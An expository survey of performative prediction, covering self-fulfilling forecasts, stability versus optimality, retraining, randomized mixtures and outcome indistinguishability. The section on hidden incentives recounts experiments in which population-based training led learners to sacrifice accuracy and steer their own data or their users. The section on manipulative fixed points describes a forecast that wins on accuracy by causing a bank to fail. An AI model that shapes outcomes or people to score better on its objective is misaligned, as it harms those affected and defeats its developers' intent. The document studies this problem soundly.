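# Outcome indistinguishability and performative omniprediction: alternatives to loss minimization when predictions change outcomes

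## When a forecast changes the outcome it forecasts

A prediction is performative when making it, or acting on it, changes the outcome it is about. Weather forecasts don't change the weather, but forecasts of loan defaults, election results and school graduation reach people who can act on them. Machine learning usually picks the model with the lowest average error on a fixed body of data, but when predictions are performative, the data depend on the model. Since 2020 computer scientists have proposed several replacements for this method. One keeps the single error score but computes it on the data that result from using the model. Another, outcome indistinguishability, replaces the score with a set of tests, and a model passes if none of them can distinguish its outcomes from real ones. Performative omniprediction applies such tests to a model of how people respond to each possible decision,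 with the aim of making one model serve many different goals.

Many US school districts use early warning systems, which estimate each student's chance of graduating so that the district can direct help to those at risk. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) starts from a problem that arises when this help works. Suppose a system gives each of 100 students a 30% chance of graduating, the school assigns them tutors, and 70 graduate. The forecast was off by 40 percentage points, but it may have been exactly right about what would have happened without the tutors. A district that scored the system on its graduation records would therefore give it a low score because the tutoring it prompted had worked.

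The school's forecast is self-negating because acting on it moves the outcome away from the forecast. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives another example, a disease forecast that prompts drastic public health measures. Other forecasts are self-fulfilling. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), the paper that brought the subject into machine learning, describes a bank that judges an applicant likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Self-fulfilling forecasts are harder to detect because the recorded outcomes match them.

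Whether a forecast fulfills or defeats itself can depend on how people respond to one another. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect most others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, so a widely believed forecast of a run can start one. Drivers choosing a route are hermits, and when a forecast tells them a road will be empty, they fill it.

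### The fixed-point argument

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy were impossible in general, because any forecast with enough authority would set off economic activity that changed the outcome. According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey that shares its main title with the 2020 paper, Morgenstern thought this problem applied to predicting social events at large and that the new statistics of the 1920s could not remove it.

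The reply came in 1954, in two separate papers. Herbert Simon wrote about election forecasts, which may draw voters to the leader (a bandwagon effect) or to the trailing candidate (an underdog effect). Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about prices and distinguished private predictions, which change nothing because nobody hears them, from public ones. All three argued that a public prediction can alter events and still come true, provided the outcome varies continuously with the prediction.

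When a forecaster announces probability p for an event, the announcement can change the event's true probability, written g(p). A forecast q is self-confirming, or a fixed point, if g(q) = q, so that announcing q makes q the true probability. For a single probability, such a forecast exists whenever g is continuous. If g(0) = 0 or g(1) = 1, then 0 or 1 is a self-confirming forecast. Otherwise, g(0) is more than 0 and g(1) is less than 1, so the graph of g starts above the diagonal, where the true and announced probabilities are equal, and ends below it. Because the graph is continuous, it must cross the diagonal, and the forecast at the crossing is self-confirming.

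This answers Morgenstern's logical objection, but it gives a forecaster no way to find q. If g(p) = 1 − p, an extreme case of self-negation, the only fixed point is 50%. A forecaster who announces 20% will see the event happen 80% of the time. If they correct the forecast to 80%, the event will happen 20% of the time, and correcting the forecast this way will keep them alternating between the two indefinitely. To go straight to 50%, they must know the curve. Palacio-Vera points out that in Grunberg and Modigliani's model the curve depends on how far sellers believe the forecast, so each degree of belief has its own correct forecast, which may exist without anyone ever learning it. In the passage that Rochberg (1967) quotes in *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*, Grunberg and Modigliani conclude only that a correct public prediction is possible if a correct private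 one is, and they leave open whether a correct private one is possible.

The argument also doesn't show that q is a good forecast to announce. The curve may cross the diagonal more than once. For example, a bank's chance of failing might be 20% if the announced chance is 30% or less, and 90% if the announced chance is 80% or more, rising linearly in between. Announcing 20%, 55% or 90% would then be correct, with 55% being the point where the sloping part of the curve crosses the diagonal. A forecaster who wanted only to be right would have no reason to prefer 20%, the forecast that makes the bank least likely to fail.

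The continuity assumption can also fail. School counsellors often give extra attention to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a set cutoff, so g can jump at the cutoff. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives a curve with no crossing, in which the true probability is one percentage point above the announcement when the announcement is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. Economists have disagreed about how much such failures matter. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a general model of exchange under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that in most cases of self-defeating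 public prediction at least one correct prediction exists in principle.

### Loss, stability and optimality

A machine-learning model makes a separate prediction for each person, whereas the economists of 1954 worked with one number for a whole market or electorate. Here x is a person's features, such as a student's grades and attendance, d is the decision the person receives, and y is the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. The response function p*(x, d) is the true probability that y = 1 for a person with features x who receives decision d. For the tutored students, p*(x, no tutor) = 0.3 and p*(x, tutor) = 0.7. Giving both numbers resolves much of the puzzle about whether the school's forecast was "correct", because a forecast of 30% alone leaves unclear which decision it assumes.

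The decision d may also be the forecast itself, if people hear it and react to it. In that case, the curve g is the response function for one fixed x.

Kim and Perdomo call this setting outcome performativity. The decision can change a person's outcome, but it does not change the features x, which come from a fixed population. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives the example of a family that buys books after learning that a model of student success counts the books in the home. Outcome performativity does not cover this case, because the model has changed x.

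A loss ℓ(x, d, y) scores a decision d after the outcome y is known, and lower is better. Squared error, (y − d)², measures a forecast's accuracy. The loss 1 − y depends only on the outcome, and is 0 if a student graduates and 1 if the student does not. A decision rule h assigns a decision h(x) to every x, and H is the class of rival rules used to judge it.

Two different rules may now enter a single calculation, one that produced the data and one whose loss we want to know. Let L(h′; h) be the expected loss of rule h′ on the data that deploying h produces:

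L(h′; h) = E[ℓ(x, h′(x), y)], where y = 1 with probability p*(x, h(x)).

The performative risk of h is its expected loss on its own data, PR(h) = L(h; h). The rule h is performatively stable if no rival has a lower loss on the data that h produced:

L(h; h) ≤ L(h′; h) for every h′ in H.

It is performatively optimal if no rival has a lower performative risk, each rival being judged on the data it would itself produce:

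L(h; h) ≤ L(h′; h′) for every h′ in H.

The two conditions differ by only one symbol, but checking them requires different evidence. One can check stability by collecting data under h and looking for a rule that fits them better. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) calls optimality "inherently a counterfactual statement", since it concerns the data that undeployed rules would have produced. A model is stable if it stops changing when its owners refit it to the data it produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a model to an echo chamber because those data contain no evidence against it, even though a better model may exist.

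Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the two conditions can lead to different models. The feature x is +1 or −1. The model forecasts ½ + θx, where θ is the number to choose. The true probability is ½ + μx + εθx, so ε measures how strongly the forecast shifts that probability. Under squared error, the stable choice is θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable model forecasts 75% for a person with x = +1, and the event happens 75% of the time. The optimal model forecasts 83%, and the event happens 77% of the time. Its forecast is more than six points too high, but its expected squared error is slightly lower, 0.183 against 0.188. Overstating the probability moves the true probability further from ½, which reduces the expected squared error by more than the overstatement adds.

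### Calibration and its stricter forms

Squared error depends on both how well a forecast matches the frequencies and how uncertain the event is to begin with. Calibration concerns only the first. A forecaster is calibrated if, among all the people given the forecast v, a fraction v have outcome 1. Errors for one group can cancel opposite errors for another, so stricter versions apply to every group in a chosen collection. Multiaccuracy requires forecasts to be right on average within each group. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires calibration within each group, so that among members of group G who receive the forecast v, a fraction v have outcome 1.

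The following made-up figures, for two schools with 100 students in each row, separate the three.

| School | Forecast chance of graduating | Graduates expected | Graduates observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 40 | 50 |
| A | 80% | 80 | 70 |
| B | 40% | 40 | 30 |
| B | 80% | 80 | 90 |

The forecaster is calibrated, because 80 of the 200 students given 40% graduate, as do 160 of the 200 given 80%. It is also multiaccurate with the two schools as the groups, since it predicts 120 graduates at each school and 120 graduate. It is not multicalibrated, because its prediction in every row is off by ten students. A counsellor at school B who relied on the 40% forecast would underestimate how much help those students need.

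When forecasts change outcomes, the last column records what happened after people received or acted on the forecasts. A self-confirming forecast passes all these checks by construction. For the bank described earlier, "20%" and "90%" are both perfectly calibrated, so we can't use calibration to choose between them.

### Why accuracy favours predictable outcomes

Squared error does choose between them. If q is self-confirming, then announcing q makes the event happen with probability q, for an error of (1 − q)², and fail to happen with probability 1 − q, for an error of q². The expected squared error is

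q(1 − q)² + (1 − q)q² = q(1 − q).

The expected error is largest, at ¼, when q is one half, and it falls to zero as q approaches 0 or 1. For the bank, the expected error is 0.16 if the forecaster announces 20% and 0.09 if the forecaster announces 90%, so the 90% forecast scores better even though it will probably cause the bank to fail.

The same holds if the forecaster may announce anything. For any announcement p, the expected squared error is g(p)(1 − g(p)) + (g(p) − p)². The first term is the outcome's remaining uncertainty, which depends on p here but is outside the forecaster's control in ordinary forecasting. The second term is the penalty for misstating the probability. In the bank example, no announcement has an expected squared error below 0.09, so 90% is performatively optimal under squared error.

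Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the change in performative risk between an old model and a new one into two parts. Learning is the change in loss on the existing data, and steering is the change in loss that results from the new model changing the data. Suppose the forecaster moves from 20% to 90%. On the data that the 20% announcement produced, where the bank fails one time in five, a forecast of 90% has an expected error of 0.65, about four times the error of the 20% forecast. Steering then reduces the error from 0.65 to 0.09, so all of the gain comes from changing how likely the bank is to fail, and none from knowing more about the bank.

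A manipulative fixed point is a self-confirming forecast that scores better because announcing it makes the outcome easier to predict, regardless of how it affects the people concerned. The manipulation doesn't have to be intentional. A training procedure that tries many announcements and keeps the one with the lowest error would arrive at 90% even without representing depositors. Such a procedure favours more certain outcomes, which can be benign. If the lower fixed point had been 5%, its error would have been 0.0475, so the same procedure would have chosen it and the bank would probably have survived. Preferring the safer announcement in the original example requires a loss that depends on whether the bank fails. If the loss is 1 for failure and 0 for survival, the expected loss is 0.2 for announcing 20% and 0.9 for announcing 90%.

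## The case for minimizing a loss on the data a model produces

Someone who favours loss minimization can accept the bank example as an argument against squared error, because a developer who wants fewer bank failures can include failures in the loss. Kim and Perdomo observe that losses in performative prediction generally serve to encourage favourable outcomes as well as accurate forecasts. The developer then measures the loss on the data the deployed model produces and reduces it with ordinary training methods. Nobody has to work out in advance how people will react, because their reactions show up in the data. Unlike outcome performativity, this approach also covers models that change people's features, such as the one that led a family to buy books.

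Let θ be a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. L(θ′; θ) is still the expected loss of model θ′ on the data that deploying θ produces, but deployment may now change the features too.

### Repeated retraining

The simplest procedure, which many organizations already follow, is to deploy a model, collect new data, fit a new model to those data and deploy it. Each new model θₜ₊₁ is the θ′ with the lowest loss L(θ′; θₜ). If the models stop changing, the last one is stable.

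In the biased-coin example, with μ and ε both 0.2, suppose the first model forecasts 50% for everyone. Among people with x = +1, the event happens 70% of the time, so the second model forecasts 70% for them. That forecast raises the frequency to 74%, so the third model forecasts 74%, which raises the frequency to 74.8%. Each round brings the forecast four fifths of the remaining distance to the stable forecast of 75%.

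Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges in this way whenever ρ = εβ/γ is below 1. The sensitivity ε is the furthest the data distribution can move when the parameters θ move by one unit. This movement is measured by the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be shifted to turn one distribution into the other. The smoothness β limits how much the slope of the loss in θ can change when a data point moves by one unit. The strong convexity γ is the least curvature of the loss in θ, and a higher γ means that the θ with the lowest loss shifts less when the data change.

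The proof compares two models one unit apart. Their data differ by at most ε, so the slopes of the two refitting problems differ by at most εβ. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, that difference in slope moves the minimum by at most εβ/γ, so the two refitted models are at most ρ = εβ/γ apart. When ρ is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two models closer together, and retraining converges to the same stable model from every starting point. The number of rounds needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ), so retraining is slow when ρ is just under 1.

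Without such a condition, retraining may never settle. In an example from the same paper, a model predicts a single number θ between 0 and 1 and is scored by squared error. The outcome is 1 if θ is below one half, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a school tutors every student whose forecast is below 50%, and tutored students always graduate while the others never do. If the school forecasts 0, everyone graduates, so it refits to 1. Then nobody graduates, and it refits to 0. The forecasts alternate forever, and no stable model exists. The forecast that minimizes the loss on the outcomes it produces is one half, with a loss of ¼.

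Retraining can fail to converge even when feedback is weak. Perdomo and colleagues also consider the loss βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1 and the outcome y equal to εθ. For a fixed y, this loss is linear in θ, so its minimum is at one end of the range. Starting anywhere except 0, retraining jumps between −1 and 1, however small ε is. The theorem therefore requires curvature in the loss as well as weak feedback.

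### A stable model can be the worst one

Where retraining converges, the stable model may also be close to optimal. Perdomo and colleagues showed that, for strongly convex losses, every stable model lies within 2Mε/γ of every optimal one, where M is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as a data point moves. If people respond weakly to the model, a developer who retrains until it stops changing gets a nearly optimal model without searching for one.

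The bound is useful only when M is small. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, constructed a problem in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk of all, and the gap between it and the optimum can be as large as one likes. Their loss for a data point z is −βθz + (γ/2)θ², and deploying θ always produces z = εθ. Set β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, and let θ range from −10 to 10. The performative risk is then −0.75θ² + 0.5θ² = −0.25θ², which is lowest, at −25, when θ is 10 or −10. (A negative loss is a gain.)

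Suppose the developer starts at the optimum, θ = 10. The data are then z = 7.5, and the best fit to them is θ = 7.5, with a loss of about −28.1. The developer expects an improvement of about 3, but deploying θ = 7.5 moves the data to 5.625, and the loss turns out to be −14.1. Each further refit also raises the loss when the developer expects it to fall. θ shrinks by a quarter each round towards 0, the only stable model, where the loss is 0. Because ρ is 0.75, the convergence theorem holds here and retraining works as intended. Widening the range of θ lowers the loss at the optimum further but does not move the stable model.

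Miller and colleagues chose this loss to make the point, and it doesn't measure forecasting accuracy. In the biased-coin example, which uses squared error, the stable model's risk was only about 0.004 above the optimum. But the construction shows that retraining can converge to a model that performs badly, even when the loss is well-behaved and the data's response to predictions is weak enough for convergence.

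### Why a single stable model can be hard to find

Retraining can fail when ρ is 1 or more. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that above this threshold, finding a stable model is computationally hard for any method. A model is δ-stable if no other model has a loss more than δ lower on the data the first model produces. They proved that finding a δ-stable model is PPAD-hard even if ρ exceeds 1 only by an amount proportional to δ.

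PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists and the difficulty lies in finding it. The standard example is a huge network of one-way streets in which each junction has at most one street in and one street out. The task is to start at a junction with no street in and find a dead end. Following the streets always leads to one, but this may take exponentially many steps, and nobody knows a fast method that works for every network. The class also includes finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player of a game gains by deviating alone. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for the whole class, and most computer scientists doubt that a fast method for the whole class exists.

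The proof turns a fixed-point problem into a retraining problem. With the loss ½θ² − θz, the best fit to data z is θ = z. If people respond to θ by producing z = g(θ), then refitting turns θ into g(θ), and the stable models are exactly the fixed points of g. For any map T whose fixed points are hard to find, the proof sets g(θ) = (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ) with a small λ. This g moves each model only slightly towards T(θ), which keeps ρ close to 1, yet it has the same fixed points as T. A smaller λ requires the solver to find the fixed point of g more precisely.

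The hardness holds even for a squared-error loss and a response that is linear apart from a constant. For δ = 0.001, problems with ρ no higher than 1.07 are already hard. Anagnostides and colleagues give a fast algorithm for problems where ρ exceeds 1 by at most an amount proportional to δ⁴. They also prove, without any assumption about PPAD, that if a method learns only by submitting a model and receiving the refitted one, the number of submissions it needs can grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

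These are worst-case results, so the problem a particular school or bank faces may be easy. A developer can also add a penalty on large parameters, which raises γ and so lowers ρ. Anagnostides and colleagues caution that a penalty large enough to bring ρ below 1 may eliminate the equilibria worth finding.

### Mixtures of models

Both obstacles, that a stable model may not exist and that it may be too hard to find, disappear if the developer is willing to randomize. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, consider a developer who draws a model at random from a mixture each time a prediction is needed. People respond to the model drawn. The mixture is δ-stable if, for every single rival θ′,

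average of L(θ; θ) ≤ average of L(θ′; θ) + δ,

where both averages run over the models θ in the mixture. In other words, when the developer pools all the data the mixture produced, no single model fits them better by more than δ.

The method for finding such a mixture comes from online learning, where a learner chooses a model θₜ in each round t, then sees a data point and incurs the loss ℓₜ(θₜ). After T rounds, the learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. A learner is called no-regret if its regret grows more slowly than T, so that its regret per round goes to zero. Ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters slightly after each data point in the direction that reduces the loss, is no-regret when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, though possibly with flat or straight parts) and its slopes are bounded.

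Farina and Perdomo proved that if a developer runs any no-regret learner for T rounds and deploys each model in turn, the mixture that gives equal weight to all T models is Regret(T)/T-stable, on average over the random data. They assume nothing about how people respond, so the result holds even if the response is strong or jumps at a cutoff.

For a fixed rival θ′, the gap in round t is ℓₜ(θₜ) − ℓₜ(θ′). By the no-regret guarantee, the observed gaps add up to at most Regret(T). Stability concerns the expected gaps, averaged over all the data that each θₜ might have produced. The learner chooses θₜ before the data point for round t is freshly drawn from the data that θₜ produces. The observed gap therefore equals the expected gap on average, whatever happened in earlier rounds, so the differences between them sum to zero in expectation. (These differences form a martingale difference sequence.)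 Dividing by T gives the result.

No-regret guarantees hold without any assumption about people because they were designed for a setting in which an adversary may choose each loss after seeing the learner's model. A population that reacts to the model can't harm the learner more than that adversary could.

The tutoring example shows what randomizing achieves. Suppose the school refits to all the outcomes so far rather than only the latest ones, which here means forecasting their average. Starting from 0, it forecasts 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, approaching one half. A model that always forecast one half would not be stable, because nobody would receive tutoring, nobody would graduate, and a forecast of 0 would fit better. The mixture contains forecasts of one half and forecasts just below it. Students with a forecast of one half don't graduate and students with a lower forecast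 do, and no single forecast fits that even split of outcomes better than one half. The mixture is also close to optimal in this example, which isn't true in general.

Randomizing has a drawback that the loss doesn't measure. Two students with identical records may receive forecasts of 50% and 49%, and only one of them gets a tutor.

The argument extends to several developers whose models affect the same people, such as competing navigation apps. If each developer runs a no-regret learner, the mixture over their joint history is stable for all of them. Earlier results required a condition that was harder to meet with each added developer. The argument also covers responses that depend on every model deployed so far, as when years of recommendations shape a listener's taste in music. In that case, it guarantees only that no fixed model would have done better over the same history.

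In an earlier paper, Perdomo used calibration tests to obtain stable randomized forecasts for settings where forecasts affect only outcomes. The newer result covers settings where the features can change too, and it applies to other losses.

### How many deployments a mixture needs

With gradient descent and a convex loss, the mixture's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many deployments. Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that deployments may be the scarcest resource. A large social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but be able to launch a new model only a few dozen times a year.

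Their faster method, published in September, starts from a different proof that stable mixtures exist. The proof uses a game in which the developer picks a mixture and an opponent picks a rival model. The opponent wins the amount by which the rival fits the mixture's data better than the mixture does. If the opponent had to choose first, the developer could deploy the rival and lose nothing. For convex losses, the minimax theorem implies that the order of play doesn't matter, so the developer can also choose first and keep every rival's advantage as close to zero as they like.

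The method finds the mixture by repeatedly cutting down the space of parameters. The developer deploys a model from the middle of the remaining region, collects data and estimates the slope of the loss on those data. The slope shows which side of the model could contain rivals that fit the data better, and the developer discards the other side. When the remaining region is small enough, the developer stops deploying models and uses the recorded slopes to compute a weight for each deployed model. With these weights, no rival beats the mixture by more than δ on the data the mixture produces.

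For a model with k parameters, the cutting method takes about k log(1/δ) deployments, leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors. With k = 10 and δ = 0.001, that is about 70, compared with about a million (1/δ²) for gradient descent. This advantage depends on the model being small. With a million parameters, the cutting method would need about seven million deployments, while gradient descent would still need about a million because its bound doesn't grow with k in the same way.

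When δ is below roughly 1/k, no method can do much better. Farina and Perdomo construct populations whose response to a model reveals only the height and slope of an unknown convex function at that point. Finding a stable mixture for such a population would also find the function's minimum. Earlier work in optimization showed that even randomized methods need on the order of k log(1/δ) queries to find that minimum.

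They also show that the developer can stop randomizing if the loss is strongly convex and smooth and ρ is at most 1, because averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture their method finds gives a single δ-stable model. This includes the case ρ = 1, for which no earlier method worked from a finite amount of data.

The convexity assumption is harder to drop. In one counterexample, θ lies between 0 and 1, deploying θ produces z = θ, and the loss is 1 − (θ − z)², so a model does better the further it is from the data. Every model has a loss of 1 on its own data. But on the data produced by any mixture of models, either θ = 0 or θ = 1 has an average loss at least ¼ lower, so no mixture is even approximately stable. The loss of a neural network is generally not convex in its parameters, so these theorems don't cover neural network training, which is what "ordinary training methods" now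 usually means.

### What each objective rewards

Stability and optimality give a developer different incentives. When a developer retrains a model, they compare candidates on fixed data, without counting how deploying each candidate would change the data. The fact that the 90% forecast for the bank would make the outcome more certain is therefore never a reason for retraining to select it. The same is true of the cutting method, which estimates slopes on data that have already been collected.

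In the bank example, retraining can still arrive at 90%, depending on the first forecast. A first forecast of 50% leads to a failure rate of 48%, then 45%, and eventually 20%. A first forecast of 60% leads to 62%, then 65%, and eventually 90%. The middle fixed point, at 55%, separates the starting forecasts that lead to 20% from those that lead to 90%, and nothing in the procedure favors either side.

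Changing the loss doesn't help here. Suppose the loss is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives. This loss doesn't depend on the forecast, so once the data are fixed, it is the same for every candidate model. Every model is then stable, including the one that causes the most failures. Putting the desired outcomes into the loss, as the reply at the start of this section suggested, therefore works only for a developer who seeks optimality.

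Optimality gives a model full credit for changing outcomes. A school wants this if its loss counts students who fail to graduate, but a bank's depositors should fear it if the loss is squared error. Anagnostides and colleagues note that a stable model corresponds to a Nash equilibrium, in which the developer takes the population's behaviour as given, while an optimal model corresponds to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the developer moves first and anticipates the response.

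To anticipate the response to a model, a developer must know something about that response. Kehrenberg and colleagues compare the search for an optimal model to a bandit problem, in which a gambler learns what each slot machine pays only by playing it. A developer learns somewhat more from each attempt, because deploying a model produces a dataset as well as a score.

Miller and colleagues identified cases in which the search is manageable. The performative risk is convex if ρ is at most ½, half the threshold for retraining, and if deploying a blend of two models never produces data with a higher loss than a blend of the two models' data. A developer can then find the minimum by trying models and moving towards the better ones. For some responses, the risk can be convex however strong they are. One example is an election in which a forecast of a large margin keeps voters at home and shifts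 the result by an amount proportional to the model's parameters. To reduce the number of deployments, the researchers propose first estimating how the data respond to the model and then minimizing the loss under that estimate. This is still loss minimization, but it loses the advantage of not having to model people's reactions.

### When training finds the incentive to steer

The incentive a system acts on depends on its training procedure as well as its stated objective. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, around the time the theory of performative prediction first appeared. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change that an algorithm causes in its own data. They call an incentive to cause such a change hidden if the learner doesn't act on it.

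In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, and its loss is the squared error. Predicting 0 for both minimizes the expected loss in the current round. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict, so a learner can lower its later loss by giving up some accuracy now. Learners trained by gradient descent alone almost never did this.

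The researchers then added population-based training, a method for tuning the settings of a learning algorithm. It trains many learners in parallel and at intervals replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often made the inaccurate prediction. The loss function was unchanged and each gradient step still responded only to the current loss, but the selection step favoured learners whose earlier predictions had made their present data easier to predict.

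A second test used a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point now and loses a full point in the next round. The agents' objective counted only the immediate reward, so an agent that behaved as intended would always defect. Agents without the selection step always defected, while agents with it often cooperated. But Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs even without a selection step. The agent usually repeated its last move, so it tended to cooperate in the same rounds in which it benefited from having cooperated before, and its estimates credited the current move with that benefit.

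These were toy problems, designed to make steering possible and easy to learn. The researchers also simulated a news recommender whose choices affected which users stayed and what interested them. Population-based training made the recommender's predictions more accurate and also made its users change faster. Among recommenders with accuracy above 60%, those trained with the selection step had changed their users more than equally accurate ones trained without it.

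The same mechanism can arise without anyone choosing population-based training. A company may train each version of a model by ordinary refitting, which ignores the effects of deployment, and then keep whichever version scored best after launch. Keeping the best scorer selects for low performative risk, and so for steering, even though no single training run does.

Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy they call context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that the data one learner has made easier goes to another. This brought steering close to the level of plain gradient descent in most versions of the two small tests, but it didn't work well in the news simulation.

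## The case for judging a predictor by tests: outcome indistinguishability

A developer who minimizes loss judges a model by a single number, which training can lower in ways the developer didn't want. The alternative is to judge the model by many tests, each chosen to expose a particular kind of mistake. Researchers first developed this approach for ordinary prediction, where forecasts don't affect outcomes. The true probability there depends only on a person's features, so p*(x, d) becomes p*(x).

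### Probabilities that nobody can observe

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) begin *Outcome Indistinguishability* by asking what it means to give a cancer patient a 70% chance of surviving five years. Those five years happen only once, and the patient either survives them or doesn't. If the patient's record contains just their age and the shape of the tumour, 70% can mean that seven in ten patients with the same record survive. But if it contains a whole genome, no other patient has the same record. We can still suppose that each patient has a true probability p*(x) of surviving, but we observe only outcomes, and from these we can't even tell whether every p*(x) is either 0 or 1.

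Suppose half the population is certain to have outcome 1 and the other half outcome 0, but no feasible calculation on people's features reveals who is in which half. A predictor that gives everyone 50% is wrong about every person, but nobody with limited computing power could show this, because outcomes drawn by flipping a coin for each person would look just like the real ones. Dwork and colleagues therefore require only that no test in a chosen class can distinguish outcomes drawn from the predictor's probabilities from real outcomes.

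To define this, pick a person at random. A real record contains the person's features x and actual outcome y. A modelled record contains the same x and an outcome ỹ drawn from the predictor, so that ỹ = 1 with probability p(x). A test A takes a record and outputs 1 or 0. The predictor satisfies outcome indistinguishability (OI), with error ε, if every test A in the class satisfies

|Pr[A = 1 on a real record] − Pr[A = 1 on a modelled record]| ≤ ε.

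The left-hand side is the test's advantage. Neither output is better than the other. A test might output 1 for every patient over 60 who survives, and the predictor passes if such patients appear about equally often in real and modelled records. The idea comes from cryptography, where a string of bits counts as random enough if no efficient algorithm can distinguish it from a truly random one.

The choice of tests determines which errors matter. Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022), in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability*, note that if the class contains every possible test, the largest advantage equals the average distance between p(x) and p*(x), so only a nearly correct predictor passes. With a smaller class, a predictor can pass despite some errors but still fail because of others. In their loan example, a low-income minority makes up 10% of applicants,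 and 40% of its members would repay. A lender's model that is 99% accurate for the majority and rejects the whole minority has an overall error of 4.9%, but is wrong about 40% of the minority. A test that outputs 1 for minority applicants who repay would expose this, because such applicants make up 4% of the real records and none of the modelled ones.

### What a test may see

Dwork and colleagues define four versions of OI, which differ in how much access a test has to the predictor. They illustrate the versions with a medical board that audits a program for predicting survival.

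| Access | What the board sees besides a patient's features and outcome | Matching condition |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Multiaccuracy |
| Sample | The program's prediction for that patient | Multicalibration |
| Query | Predictions for any other patients the board chooses | Stronger than multicalibration |
| Code | The program itself | At least as strong as query access |

Whether the board sees the predictions makes a large difference. Suppose every patient's true probability of survival is 50%, and a program assigns each one 0% or 100% by coin flip. A board that can't see the predictions would find nothing wrong, because they average about 50% in any large group it might check. A board that sees them would notice that only about half of the patients given 100% survived.

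The matches in the last column follow from a short calculation. For a person with features x and prediction p, the test outputs A(x, p, 1) if the outcome is 1 and A(x, p, 0) if it is 0. Let

c(x, p) = A(x, p, 1) − A(x, p, 0).

If the outcome is 1 with probability q, the test's expected output is A(x, p, 0) + q·c(x, p). In real records q is p*(x), and in modelled records it is p(x). The first term is the same in both, so the difference between real and modelled records is

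E[c(x, p(x)) · (p*(x) − p(x))].

A test therefore amounts to a way of weighting people, and a predictor passes if its weighted errors average to nearly zero. An auditor can estimate this average without knowing p*(x) by using the actual outcome y in its place.

If the test isn't given the prediction, the weight depends only on x, and the condition is multiaccuracy. If the weight depends only on the prediction, the condition is calibration. If the weight depends on both, the condition is multicalibration. To check group G at prediction v, an auditor can use a test that outputs 1 only when the person is in G, the prediction is v and the outcome is 1. Its weight is 1 for people in G with prediction v and 0 for everyone else.

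For example, the forecaster in the first section's table of 400 students at two schools is calibrated and multiaccurate but not multicalibrated. A test that uses only the outcome and the school, or only the outcome and the forecast, therefore has no advantage. But a test that outputs 1 for students at school B who had a 40% forecast and graduated does so for 30 of the 400 real records and, on average, 40 of the 400 modelled ones, an advantage of 2.5 percentage points.

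The forecast for those students was off by ten points, but they make up only a quarter of the records, so the advantage is 2.5 points. To guarantee accuracy within small groups, the auditor must therefore set ε well below the error they will accept in each group.

Query access adds power only if the board can choose its queries after seeing the record. Dwork and colleagues show that if the board makes its queries in advance and keeps a short summary of the answers, tests with sample access can replace the tests with query access. With later queries, a fast test can use the predictor's answers to compute things it couldn't compute quickly alone. To show this, they construct a population in which some people's outcomes encode the answers to an easy counting problem, others' encode the answers to a harder one, and so on. Each test checks the answers at one level by querying the predictor about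 the level below. Every test is quick, but a predictor that passes them all must solve the hardest problem. Under a standard assumption about how hard these problems are, such a predictor can need far more computation than any of the tests. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors of the risk scores used in courts should be able to query the algorithm, not just read its past predictions.

### Auditing and updating

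OI predictors exist for all four kinds of access, and Dwork and colleagues prove this with an algorithm that builds one. It starts by predicting 50% for everyone and then repeats two steps:

1. Look for a test in the class whose advantage is above ε. If there is none, stop.
2. Let Δ be the rate at which this test outputs 1 on real records minus the rate on modelled ones. Change each person's prediction from p(x) to p(x) + (Δ/2)·c(x, p(x)), and replace any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1.

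Suppose we start from the school forecasts instead, and the only test outputs 1 for graduates of school B whose forecast was below 50%. The first audit gives Δ = −2.5 points, so the update lowers the forecast for school B's students by 1.25 points, from 40% to 38.75%. Each further round removes an eighth of the remaining error. If ε is one percentage point, the algorithm stops after seven rounds with a forecast of about 33.9%, compared with a true graduation rate of 30%.

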